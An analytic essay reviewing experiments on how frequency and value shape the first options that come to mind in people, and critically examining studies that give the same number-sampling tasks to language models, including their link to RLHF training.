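The first experiment covered 40 quantities, such as hours of television a day, books read a year and lies told a week. The researchers recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and asked some of them for averages and the others for ideals. Nobody gave both, so participants were less likely to guess what the study was about. Another 100 people saw only a phrase naming the quantity and typed the first number that came to mind. The instructions said that there was no correct answer, and a timer counted down from five seconds, although participants could still answer after it ran out. Each person saw 20 of the 40 quantities. These are some of the mean answers:

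| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69 | 7.84 | 7.32 |
| Books read a year | 7.22 | 17.40 | 8.45 |
| Minutes waiting for customer service | 20.21 | 3.88 | 13.29 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 4.00 | 5.58 | 6.33 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables a month | 40.00 | 94.96 | 39.16 |
| Drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend | 11.12 | 6.63 | 15.64 |

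For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number fell between the average and the ideal, as it does in the first four rows. It overshot the ideal for three, including exercise. For the other 11, the average fell between it and the ideal. The most striking of these is drinks, where people may have thought of a stereotype.

Bear and colleagues compare the 26 with a chance rate of one in three, since a number can fall below, between or above the other two. That rate is too low. If people reported the average with some random error, about half the first numbers would land on the ideal side of it, and most of those would fall short of a distant ideal. A fairer test compares the share of first numbers on the ideal side of the average with one half. Of the 40, 29 were on that side, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time.

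A regression on the logarithms of the answers gave the average a coefficient of 0.77 and the ideal 0.18. Halving the average would therefore lower the first number by about 41%, compared with 12% for halving the ideal. The evidence still favoured including the ideal in the regression, by about 700 to 1 under the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

None of this shows how people combine the two. The first number for television is 29% of the way from the average to the ideal. That could be because 29% of people think of an ideal amount and the rest think of an average one. It could also be because everyone's thoughts follow the product of two bell curves, one for frequency and one for goodness, and the goodness curve has 2.4 times the variance of the frequency curve. We would need the whole distribution of answers to tell these explanations apart.

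### How a product differs from an average

Take three options, with value weights that come from a softmax of their goodness:

| Option | Frequency | Value weight | Product, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and bad | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Common and good | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Rare and good | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The average describes a person who thinks of something common half the time and something good the other half. Either property is enough, so the common but bad option still comes to mind a quarter of the time. With the product, an option must be both common and good to come to mind often. A very good option that nobody has ever taken gets a product of zero, but the average gives it half its value weight.

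The middle row is the most useful for an experiment. Under the product, the common and good option has a probability of 0.75, well above both its frequency and its value weight. An average of the two, however weighted, cannot exceed the larger one, which is 0.475 here.

### An invented hobby

To control both factors, Bear and colleagues made up a hobby called "flubbing". They showed 400 participants 100 numbers, one at a time. Each was the number of minutes a different person had supposedly flubbed in the past week, and beside it was a health grade from A+ to D−. Half the participants read that doctors recommend flubbing as much as possible, and the rest read that more than a few minutes a week carries serious health risks. The grades rose or fell in even steps between 20 and 80 minutes and stayed constant outside that range.

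The researchers also varied how often each number appeared. In one version, the minutes formed a single bell curve around 45, with a standard deviation of 15. In the other, they formed two narrow clusters around 35 and 75, each with a standard deviation of 5. After the hundredth number, the researchers asked participants, without warning, for the first number of minutes of flubbing that came to mind. Participants then estimated the average they had seen.

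The first number people typed averaged 60.5 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 33.8 when it was unhealthy. Their estimates of the average differed in the same direction, at 49.5 and 40.8, although the minutes came from the same distributions in both cases. So what is good, or perhaps the number they had just typed, slightly influenced people's sense of what is common. But the gap between the first numbers was three times as wide, so misjudged frequencies can't explain most of it.

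Bear and colleagues then fitted three models to all the answers at once. A lower negative log-likelihood means a better fit:

| Model | Probability proportional to | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | Stat(x) + C | 1,674 |
| Sum | w₁ Stat(x) + w₂ Ideal(x) + C | 1,642 |
| Product | Stat(x) × Ideal(x) + C | 1,567 |

The constant C gives every number a small chance of coming to mind. The product did better than the sum, with an evidence ratio of more than 10³², even though the sum had two more adjustable parameters. This ratio is so large because it accumulates over nearly 400 answers. For a typical answer, the product's predicted probability was about 1.2 times the sum's. The researchers didn't fit a model with goodness alone because they considered it obviously false.

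The two-cluster version separates the models best. When flubbing is healthy, 95 minutes has the top grade, but almost nobody in the data flubs for that long. The sum still gives 95 a bonus for being healthy, while the product gives it almost no probability. The product also makes a number near 75 about ten times as likely as one near 35, if the two clusters are equally common and C is left out. The researchers judged that the product fit particularly well in the two-cluster groups. In the single-cluster groups, it put slightly too much probability on the less healthy amounts.

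### The fitted goodness curve

The 2018 paper doesn't use a softmax by name. For healthy flubbing below 80 minutes, its goodness function is

Ideal(x) = exp[c(x − 80)] + b

and above 80 minutes it is 1. For unhealthy flubbing the curve is flipped. The best fit had c = 0.084, b = 0.047 and C = 0.0005.

The exponential part, exp(cx), is already a preference factor, because grades rise linearly with minutes. Its β is 1/c, or about 12 minutes, so every 12 extra minutes of healthy flubbing multiply the weight by e. Multiplying a bell curve by this factor shifts the curve by c times its variance without changing its width. Here the shift is 0.084 × 225, or about 19 minutes, so the pure product would move the peak of the single cluster from 45 minutes to about 64.

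The baseline b makes the fitted model less of a product than it looks. Multiplying out the formula gives

Stat(x) exp[c(x − 80)] + b Stat(x) + C

which is a mixture. Some answers follow the product, others follow frequency alone, and the rest are spread evenly over all numbers. For healthy flubbing with one cluster, and answers limited to between 0 and 100 minutes, the exponential part accounts for only about half the total. The best-fitting model thus treats a good many answers as coming from something other than frequency times an exponential of goodness.

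None of the models fitted to the experiment's data allows frequency an exponent, so people could exaggerate differences in frequency, as a low temperature does, without the fits detecting it. Each participant also gave only one number, so the distribution that matched the product is a distribution over people. The data would look the same if each participant had a single fixed number in mind and those numbers followed that distribution across people.

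A smaller follow-up with 101 people tested whether any extra information would have changed the answers. One group saw descriptions of how healthy each amount was, from "Very Good" to "Very Bad". The other saw the altitude at which each person flubbed, from "Very High" to "Very Low", and learned that altitude makes no difference to how enjoyable flubbing is. First numbers averaged 34.6 minutes with the health descriptions and 41.2 with the altitudes, a barely significant difference (p = 0.038). This suggests that not just any label would have the same effect. But the study can't separate the effect of goodness from that of relevance, because altitude was irrelevant as well as neutral.

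A further experiment in the 2020 article replicated the findings in a visual domain, so they are less likely to be a quirk of how people handle numbers.

### Why the two might multiply

Bear and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that people have separate reasons for thinking of common actions and good ones. Perhaps they think of common actions because they will often meet others doing them, and of good actions because they need to plan. That would explain why each factor has an influence, but separate reasons fit more naturally with a sum than with a product. The second explanation is that thinking time is scarce. Nearly everything a person could do this afternoon is too odd to be practical or too bad to want. People can save time by considering only actions that are both reasonably common and fairly good, which excludes trips to the moon and bank robberies.

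*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), which studies the same question in language models, points to a parallel in work on navigation. In that work, an ideal learner recalls past experiences according to their "gain", roughly how valuable they are, and their "need", roughly how often the situation occurs. The parallel supports the idea that an efficient mind would use both quantities, but it is not evidence that people do.

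### Past value and present value

The flubbing experiment can't show whether what comes to mind depends on how good an option usually is or on how good it would be now, because participants had no experience of flubbing beyond the numbers they had just read. With familiar things, the two can differ. Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied this difference in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States, reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* (2021). They argue that options come to mind according to cached value, a stored estimate of how good something has generally been. Looking up that estimate takes less effort than working out how an option would turn out today.

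*What comes to mind?* (Mills and Phillips, 2022) describes how people who have to name the food they would least like for dinner can't help thinking of foods they generally like. Someone who ate tacos yesterday may not want them tonight but still thinks of them, if only to reject them.

Two equally common foods might have usual value weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If goodness meant fitness for the task, a request for the worst dinner would reverse the weights, and the disliked food would come to mind 80% of the time. If goodness means cached value, that food comes to mind 20% of the time, as it would for an ordinary dinner. So Morris and colleagues amend the product more than they oppose it. G(x) becomes the value an option has had in the past, and a separate process then judges whether the option suits the current task.

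### Extreme outcomes

Falk Lieder's theory of utility-weighted sampling also multiplies probability by something to do with value, but the something is extremity. In a talk on why people overweight extreme events, Lieder (2016) gives the probability of imagining an outcome o as

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|

where p(o) is the outcome's probability and |Δu(o)| is how extreme its utility is, whether good or bad.

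The argument starts with a person who must judge an action by imagining only a few of its outcomes. Suppose the action has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so it loses about 9 on average. Someone who imagines ten outcomes at their true frequencies will miss the disaster 90% of the time and conclude that the action is safe. If the person instead samples outcomes in proportion to their probability times the size of the gain or loss, the disaster makes up 91% of what they imagine. To correct for this oversampling, they average the outcomes using the weights p(o)/q(o), where p(o) is an outcome's true probability and q(o) is its probability of being imagined. The correction is imperfect with few samples, but the estimate is much less likely to leave out a rare catastrophe.

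The two products give very different probabilities to bad options. For example, an ordinary option might have a probability of 0.8 and a utility of 0.5, and two rare ones might have a probability of 0.1 each and utilities of 2 and −2. If extremity means the utility's distance from zero, Lieder's rule gives the ordinary option 50% and each of the others 25%. The product with a softmax at β = 1 gives 64% to the ordinary option, 36% to the very good one and less than 1% to the very bad one.

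The flubbing results favour goodness over extremity. If extremity means distance from a middling grade, reversing which end is healthy leaves the extremity of every amount unchanged, so the first numbers should have been about the same in both conditions. They differed by 27 minutes. If the health risk counted as more extreme than the benefit, the answers should have moved towards the unhealthy end, but they moved towards the healthy end. However, Lieder's theory concerns people weighing the consequences of an action, and the participants had no decision to make. A person deciding whether to take up flubbing might well think of the illness first.

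### Striking animals and serious crimes

Mills and Phillips doubt that value has a special role. People asked to think of a crime probably think of murder before jaywalking, even though jaywalking is common and among the least bad crimes. This example appeals to intuition, but detailed experiments accompany it.

First, 123 people listed ten members of each of several categories. Seven categories were usable, including zoo animals, jobs, sports and vegetables. Another 147 people compared random pairs of items within a category, and the researchers drew a list of features from their remarks. For example, a panther and an owl both eat meat, but only the owl can fly. The researchers added some features that they expected to matter less, such as having large feet for one's body size. Another 292 people then rated how well each feature described each item. Zoo animals had 30 features, so each animal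 was a point in a 30-dimensional space.

Some features predicted well which animals came to mind. Striking animals came to mind more often, and quiet ones less often. Several useful predictors had nothing to do with value, such as being active by day, or seemed opposed to it, such as being dangerous. Mills and Phillips propose that the features that matter are the ones people rely on most to represent the category. To measure this, they gave 300 more people 30 seconds at a time to list members with a given feature, and scored the feature higher when people gave more answers and gave them faster. Features that scored higher also better predicted what came to mind. The correlation was 0.61 across all seven categories, and ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

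Part of that correlation may come from the method itself. If lions, tigers and elephants come to mind easily for some other reason, people will also be quick to list large animals and dangerous animals, because lions, tigers and elephants are both. Size and danger would then look important without being the reason these animals come to mind.

Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes a later, larger version of the work, with seven experiments and more than 2,000 participants. When people thought of zoo animals, a lion came to mind about 90% of the time and a warthog hardly ever did. In one experiment, participants imagined taking children who are frightened of large animals to a zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, striking, dangerous animals still came to mind first, and people settled on something cute only afterward. This is evidence against the idea that options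 come to mind because they are good for the task at hand. But it fits cached value as well as it fits relevant features, because lions are what people usually go to a zoo to see.

The disputed formulas are more alike than they seem. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of goodness and log frequency. One could turn Mills and Phillips's proposal into a formula by adding more features to this sum and letting the weights depend on the category. Goodness would have a large weight for dinners and little or none for crimes.

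Testing the product formula requires ratings of goodness that are independent of the thoughts it is meant to explain, as the ideals and health grades were in the experiments by Bear and colleagues. A defender of the formula could reply that being striking is what makes a zoo animal good, and being serious is what makes a crime a good example of one. But if goodness is defined by whatever comes to mind, the formula would fit by definition, just as it does when a language model's reward is computed from its own log-ratios.

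People seem to make the same calculation in reverse when they interpret one another. *Inverse option generation* describes a friend who is deciding what to cook for a vegetarian couple and mentions pizza, burritos and penne alfredo. Pizza is common enough to come to mind anyway, but a less common dish suggests that the friend especially likes it. Across four studies, *Inverse option generation* found that people draw inferences of this kind. If thoughts follow the product of likelihood and value weight, and pizza is twenty times as common as penne alfredo but both come to mind equally readily, the penne must have twenty times the value weight. The studies show that people expect thoughts to depend on both frequency and value, but not whether thoughts actually do.

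A variation on the altitude experiment could help decide between goodness and relevance. Telling participants that they will later answer questions about altitude would make altitude relevant but still neither good nor bad. A shift in their first numbers would then favour Mills and Phillips's relevance account, and no shift would favour goodness.

### Retrieval before judgement

Goodness may also play no part in bringing thoughts to mind and only decide which ones people report. *Retrieval-constrained valuation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions in which people have to come up with the options themselves. In their account, semantic memory (general knowledge about things and categories) limits the options that a person can then evaluate. In Neuroscience News' *How Imperfect Memory Causes Poor Choices*, Zhang says that open-ended choices increased activity in brain regions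 for memory retrieval and communication between those regions and the ones for valuation. Choosing from a list activated the valuation regions but activated the memory regions much less.

This account predicts that a good and common option may not come to mind if nothing in the question prompts it. Someone asked to name a snack may not think of soup, even if they like it and eat it often, because they think of it as a meal. A product of overall frequency and overall goodness cannot explain such gaps unless Stat(x) depends on the wording of the question.

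Retrieval followed by judgement can also approximate a product. If a person silently retrieves two of the three options in the table at their natural frequencies, then reports one with odds given by the value weights, the common and bad option gets 0.25, the common and good one 0.61, and the rare and good one 0.14. The 0.61 is already higher than any average could reach. With more silent retrievals, the results approach the product's 0.08, 0.75 and 0.17, because the person is in effect doing soft best-of-n sampling. The five-second timer in the first experiment discouraged long deliberation, but five seconds is enough to think of two numbers and prefer one. The experiments therefore support a product in what people report, but leave it uncertain whether goodness already affects what they retrieve.

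### First answers and wandering thoughts

Bear and colleagues describe their subject as thought without an explicit goal, but their participants had to answer a question with a single number, and the question fixed the category and units of the answer. Molinaro and Bar (2025), in *Spontaneous thought as play*, use "spontaneous thought" more loosely, to include mind-wandering, daydreaming and fantasy. They say people spend between 25% and 50% of their lives on thoughts largely detached from what they are doing. In such thought, nobody asks a question, the possible topics are unlimited, and one thought leads to another.

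The product does not account for that last feature. If it applied unchanged to every thought in a sequence, each would be drawn independently, and the rare and good option in the table would come up twice in a row about 3% of the time. Mildner and Tamir, in *Spontaneous Thought as an Unconstrained Memory Process* (2019), expect successive thoughts to be related. They propose that a drifting context, influenced by a person's surroundings and inner state, determines which part of memory the person explores next. General knowledge supplies a framework, and memories of particular events fill it in. On this view, a thought about a beach makes a thought about last summer more likely, regardless of how common or good a topic last summer is.

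*Beyond Memory*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that association from one thought to the next can't explain planning. It separates the content of thoughts from their dynamics, or how one leads to another. One person may think of a friend's birthday, then cake, then a bakery in another town. Another may go from the birthday to the guest list, the date and the invitations, because the goal of holding a party stays in place and selects each step. A memory theory can explain why thoughts about the party become more likely, but *Beyond Memory* argues that a stronger pull towards a topic differs from a goal that organises several steps in a row.

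The evidence for this is indirect. Daydreams about the future involve more inner speech and more structured sequences than other daydreams, and they depend on working memory. Planning during mind-wandering also activates brain networks associated with control. But according to the abstract, most studies record only whether a thought concerned the future or a goal, not whether each thought served the one before it. The abstract's proposed account is a mixture, in which people drift by association for a while, take up a goal, and then drop it.

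Molinaro and Bar's examples are even harder to explain as a product of likelihood and goodness. A person may idly work out how to survive a plane crash by using a blanket as a parachute, which is neither a common thought nor a good plan. They compare such thoughts to children's play and argue that pursuing a fictional goal is useful practice even if the goal is absurd. Their article presents no new data, but unrealistic daydreams are not unusual. One could call the daydream good because it is entertaining, but that again defines goodness to fit the thought. Recurring worries look like another exception, though Molinaro and Bar exclude rumination from spontaneous thought because emotional stress constrains it too tightly.

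To apply the product to a wandering mind, researchers would first have to decide what Stat(x) means. For minutes of flubbing, it was a list of 100 numbers. For a daydream, it could be how often the event happens in the world, how often it has happened to this person, or how often the person has thought about it before. The last measure counts past thoughts, so it could already include the effects of their value. Researchers would then need to interrupt the same people many times, collect separate ratings of how common and how good each thought's subject is, and check whether including the preceding thought improves predictions of the next one. If it does, as both the memory theory and the goal theory predict, frequency and goodness could at most describe what a person tends to think about over a long period.

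## Language models given the human task

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can easily give it the first-number task that Bear and colleagues gave to people. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) ran this task in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, using an invented hobby, real quantities and patients' recovery times. They expanded the work in a 2025 conference paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They conclude that a model's answers, like people's, combine a descriptive component (what is common) with a prescriptive one (what is ideal).

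In separate conversations, they ask a model for the average of a quantity, A, its ideal, I, and a sample value, S. The shift is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

which is positive when the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between A and I gives a normalised shift, which is 0 at the average and 1 at the ideal. For daily hours of television, people's answers had a normalised shift of 0.29. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, a shift of 0.07.

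### The invented hobby

The hobby is "glubbing", a close copy of the flubbing in the human experiment. As in the single-cluster flubbing data, the prompt lists 100 graded amounts from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, here in hours, and asks for a sample number. In different versions the best grades go to high numbers, to low numbers or, as a control, to numbers near 45. Each version ran 100 times. These are the mean samples:

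| Model | Low numbers good | Middle numbers good | High numbers good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-70b | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7b | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |

Every model's mean was 7 to 11 higher when high numbers were good than when low numbers were good, compared with a difference of 27 for people on the same scale. The effect persisted across ten rewordings of the request to GPT-4, including one that told it to make sure the sample followed the distribution. With random grades or no grades, the samples did not shift significantly. GPT-4 also reported an average of about 45 in all three versions, so it had not misread the numbers. People's estimates of the average did change with the grades.

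This is fairly good evidence that values stated in a prompt influence the number a model gives, though some details are weaker than the paper suggests. Mixtral's samples rose above the average when low numbers were good, and the paper counts this as a significant result although it goes against the theory. According to the main text, only the grades differed between versions, but the full prompts also contain doctors' advice. In the low-is-good version, the advice is that "a few minutes" a week is safe, which may lower answers by itself. Some figures also look like copying errors. For example, the rewordings about creativity and about social skills have identical means and standard deviations but different p-values.

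### Why a shifted mean does not show a product

GPT-4's mean of 46.7 is consistent with the product of a bell curve and a very weak exponential, but also with a model that answers 45 on 95% of runs and 80 on the rest. Sivaprasad and colleagues quote the softmax formula that best fitted the human data, but they don't fit it, or any alternative, to a model's answers.

The reported figures fit a simple product poorly. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential factor doesn't change its width, so the samples should have a standard deviation of about 15. When high numbers were good, the standard deviation was 4.6 for Llama-3-70b and 4.7 for GPT-3.5. A product could be that narrow only if the frequencies were raised to a power of about 10, as if the model were sampling at a low temperature. The full prompt's request for a number "to represent" glubbing hours may be partly responsible, since a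 representative number should be near the middle.

A product would also move the mean equally far in both directions when the grades are reversed, but GPT-4's mean moved up by 1.8 and down by 8.5. The researchers also raised the mean of the hours from 45 to 545 in steps of 100. If the spread and the grading stayed the same, a product with a fixed β would shift every mean by the same amount. When high numbers were graded as good, GPT-4's shifts were 1, 7, 16, 16, 44 and 4.

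In a talk abstract, Sivaprasad describes language models as "value optimizers". That description is too strong for these results, because the top grade began at about 80 hours and an optimiser would have answered 80 or more.

### Five hundred real quantities

In the second experiment, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The researchers chose 500 quantities, such as the number of graffiti incidents in a city each month, from ten areas of life. They asked GPT-4 for the average, ideal and sample of each quantity ten times each. After they removed 10 quantities for which the prompts failed and 46 whose average and ideal were equal, the sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 304 of 444, or 68%. A split this uneven would be practically impossible if the side were random.

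They repeated this on other models, including five pairs of base and tuned Llama models. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The share was significantly above half for every base model except the smallest. It rises with size within each family and is higher for each tuned model than for its base model. Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the pull towards ideals seems to come from pretraining, and that it grows with RLHF and model size. If the other models had about as many usable quantities as GPT-4, each difference between base and tuned has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Most of the five differences are therefore unconvincing alone, but all are in the same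 direction.

The share measures how often a sample falls on the ideal side, not how far the ideal pulls it, so it also depends on how noisy the answers are. If the ideal always pulls the sample by 1 and the random error has a standard deviation of 5, about 58% of samples fall on the ideal side. If the standard deviation shrinks to 2, the share rises to 69%, although the pull hasn't changed. Larger models probably make fewer random errors, and tuned models give less varied answers than base models, so both trends in the table could appear without any increase in the pull. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the tuned models went through supervised fine-tuning as well.

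### A default answer of three

The first version of the paper relied on a smaller test, with 36 of the quantities from the human study. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side for 24 of them (p = 0.033). The individual answers, which are still in an appendix of the expanded version, are strange:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 |
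| % of students cheating on an exam | 67.30 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Times checking a phone a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.60 |
| Minutes on social media a day | 144.10 | 30.00 | 3.05 |
| Computer crashes a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.80 |

Of the 36 mean samples, 25 lie between 2.4 and 3.8. In a repeat at temperature zero with all 40 quantities, every sample was between 2 and 4. The samples follow neither what is common nor what is ideal. Yet 3.70 calories still counts as a success under the measure, because 3.70 and the ideal are both below the average. The normalised shift there is 6, meaning that the sample is six times as far from the average as the ideal is.

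A program that answered 3 to every question would have been on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 quantities (p = 0.006), two more than GPT-4. A small number is usually on the ideal side because many of the quantities are bad things (GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of them) and most of the averages are above 3. For ten quantities, 3 and the ideal lie on opposite sides of the average, and GPT-4's sample was on the same side as 3 in all ten. This test therefore provides no evidence of a pull towards ideals.

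The expanded version doesn't show whether the same thing happened with the 500 quantities, because it lists the quantities but not the answers, and GPT-4's share, 68%, is close to its 67% in the smaller test. The paper's example question for the larger test is a full sentence, "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?", which might prevent arbitrary small answers. But the prompts printed for the human study's quantities are fragments such as "number of sugary drinks for a person to consume in a week". The prompts for ideals also use "for a person to consume", while those for averages use "a person consumes", so a model could easily treat the sample prompt as a request for a recommendation.

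An easy check for a default number would be to report separately the quantities whose ideal is above the average, such as exercise and trees planted. A pull towards ideals should raise those samples, whereas a small default number would usually lower them. The 36-quantity test included six such quantities, and GPT-4's sample was above the average for only two, coffee and laundry, both with averages of about 2.

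The default also undermines the comparison of people's and models' ideals. People's and GPT-4's normalised shifts had a correlation of −0.02, which Sivaprasad and colleagues take as a sign that the two have different values. But answers near 3 to every question would produce a correlation near zero whatever the model's ideals were.

### Typical answers and averages

Even a model with no default number could appear to favour ideals, because the average of a quantity often differs from its most common value. Suppose 70% of people get no parking tickets in a year, 20% get one, and 10% get ten. The average is 1.2, but a model that always gives the most common answer will give zero, which is also the ideal. Running the prompt ten times doesn't help if the answer is zero each time.

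Tuned models are likely to behave this way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that these models can describe a distribution in words, but their individual answers don't vary as the distribution requires. It traces the failure to their next-token probabilities and links it to post-training for following instructions. A gap between A and S may therefore reflect the difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it, without any influence from value. For good things with a few extreme cases, like books read in a year, the typical answer is below the average and the ideal is above it, so separating the quantities by direction would help here too. The objection doesn't apply to glubbing, because the typical value and the average of its bell curve are the same.

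### Recovery times and good examples

In the medical case, GPT-4 played a doctor and gave a recovery time in weeks for each of 35 lists of four symptoms. For 26 of the lists, the sampled time fell on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.003), and the ideal was usually shorter than the average. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that such a bias could cause patients to leave hospital too early.

Much of the shift could come from rounding. Of the 34 rows in the published table, 27 have an average that ends in half a week, as if the model had taken the midpoint of a range such as two to three weeks. In four rows, the sample and the ideal are both the whole number just below the average, for example 12 weeks against an average of 12.5. Only four different symptom lists have a sample more than a week below the average. Some lists describe lasting conditions, such as tremors with stiffness and slowed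 movement, for which a recovery time makes little sense. Larger shifts, such as a sample of 2.5 weeks against an average of 4.5 for painful urination, fit the theory, but for thirst and frequent urination the sample was 12 weeks, above both the average of 9.5 and the ideal of 4.

The paper also repeats an older human study of what makes something a typical member of its category. GPT-4 rated six descriptions in each of eight categories for how average, how ideal and how prototypical they were. The prototype rating was on the ideal side of the average rating for 39 of 46 descriptions. An inspiring teacher with extraordinary results scored 1 for average, 7 for ideal and 6.7 for prototypical. However, one of the three questions behind the prototype score asks whether the description is a "good example", which invites a judgement of quality. A car that runs on vegetable oil and solar power scored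 6.5 on that question but only 1.5 on each of the other two.

### The two formulas term by term

The human formula and the target distribution have the same algebraic form, but their terms refer to different things:

| Term | First thoughts in people | Target of penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often an option occurs in the world or in a list | Probability of an exact text under the reference model |
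| Value | Ideals or grades, rated or stated separately | Score from a reward model or checker |
| Scale | Estimated afterwards from people's answers | β, which developers choose |
| Options | Values of one named quantity | Every possible text |
| Data | Usually one answer per person | Any number of answers from one model |
| Origin of the product | Unknown, perhaps calculated during the search for an answer | Trained into the network beforehand |

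The terms in the first two rows can favour opposite answers. In the glubbing prompt, high numbers are good for the people who glub, but the reward scores an answer to the user's request, which is for a sample. A rater who wanted a faithful sample would have no reason to prefer 60 to 45, and might well prefer 45. If all plausible numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps their relative odds from the reference model. Training with a KL penalty therefore gives no reason to expect the shift in the glubbing experiment. Either the reference model already had the shift, or the reward model happened to favour numbers with good grades, which one could measure.

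The β values also can't be meaningfully compared until both value scales have the same units. The β of about 12 minutes for flubbing measures how strongly people's answers depended on health grades, while a developer's β of 0.001 is a training setting for a reward with its own units.

The last two rows affect what an experiment can establish. A single prompt gives a model's probabilities for every number from 0 to 100, so researchers can test the formula on one model. With the human data, they can test it only for a group, so they can't establish whether any individual multiplies the formula's two terms.

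### Preferences already in human text

Base models have had no preference training, yet four of the five base models in the table gave more answers on the ideal side than chance. One explanation is that the people who wrote the training text had already mixed frequency with value. If they wrote about things in proportion to how readily those things came to mind, a base model that matched the text would give an option y the probability

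π_base(y) ∝ Stat(y) exp(G(y)/β_h)

where β_h is the scale of human value-weighting. Penalised training with this model as its reference would then have the target

π*(y) ∝ Stat(y) exp(G(y)/β_h + r(y)/β)

Preferences would enter twice, first in the base model and again in tuning. Suppose two hobbies are equally common, one of them is better by 1 in both goodness and reward, β_h is 1 and β is 0.5. The base model would favour the better hobby by 2.7 to 1 and the tuned model by 20 to 1, so tuning would account for a factor of only 7.4. This is consistent with the training formula, which lets the reference model contain any preferences, but it means that "base likelihood" would not be neutral.

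The argument has content only if Stat is how often things happen in the world. If Stat is how often they appear in text, a perfect base model equals Stat and there is no second factor to find. Text also differs from the world for reasons unrelated to goodness. Newspapers report more murders than uneventful walks home, so text on some subjects favours what is extreme or alarming. People also often write down recommendations. A phrase like "hours of sleep a night" often precedes advice to get eight, and a model could learn to continue it with 8 even if people's spontaneous thoughts had never favoured the ideal.

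The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between these possibilities. The default-answer problem may also affect the base models' results, and Llama 3's training text is recent enough to include some chatbot answers. The glubbing table is more suggestive, because it lists Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-70b under the names the paper uses elsewhere for base models. If they are base models, stated value influences the answer before any tuning, even for a hobby that appears in no training text.

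The project's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), calls the bias "a first-order property of autoregressive sampling", which means generating text one token at a time. Autoregressive sampling can't be the cause, since any distribution over responses, with or without a preference factor, can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. The same page also lists the source of the ideals as an open question, which is more plausible.

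### RLHF as fast and slow thinking

Khanh Nguyen's *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (2023) links the formula more closely to human thought. It starts from a theory of conversation in which a speaker considers both what would be natural to say and how a listener would take it. The best choice of words follows the probability that the speaker would think of a sentence multiplied by the probability that a listener would understand it as intended.

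In RLHF, the reference model corresponds to the speaker and exp(r/β) to the listener. Computing their product for every request would be slow, so training produces a network that approximates the result quickly. Nguyen compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The language model is the fast system, and the slow system, which includes the reward model, trains it.

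The analogy describes training well and explains why a quick answer can reflect values without any deliberation. It also resembles the cached value that Morris and colleagues describe in people. But people can usually still deliberate when a fast answer seems wrong, whereas an ordinary tuned model answers users without its reward model. Best-of-n sampling restores that check by scoring several candidate answers. Reasoning before answering also lets the model reconsider, though no separate model scores the alternatives. The analogy assumes that both people's and models' outputs follow the product of base likelihood and a preference softmax. It shows how a network could come to approximate that product, but it is not evidence that people's first thoughts arise in the same way.

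### An experiment on matched models

Researchers could test whether the likeness is more than algebraic by giving a set of invented hobbies to people, a base model and tuned copies of that model. They would train the copies directly from the base model with a KL penalty, a known β and no supervised stage, so that the base model is the reference. They would train one copy with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Another would get the same reward for every valid number, to control for the effects of training itself.

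The prompts would have to be identical except for the frequencies and grades, and take the form of a document that a base model can continue. Instead of collecting samples, the researchers would read off each model's probability for every number from 0 to 100. They would then fit

log P(x) = a log Stat(x) + b G(x) + constant

where a measures the influence of frequency and b that of value. In people, the same equation would describe the distribution of answers across participants.

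Varying frequency and grade independently would show whether the two multiply. Suppose two numbers are common, with frequencies of 0.4 each, and two are rare, with 0.1 each. One number in each pair is good, with a value weight of 0.375, and the other is bad, with 0.125. If frequency and value multiply, the good number is three times as likely as the bad one in both pairs. If they are averaged equally instead, the good number is 1.5 times as likely in the common pair and 2.1 times as likely in the rare pair.

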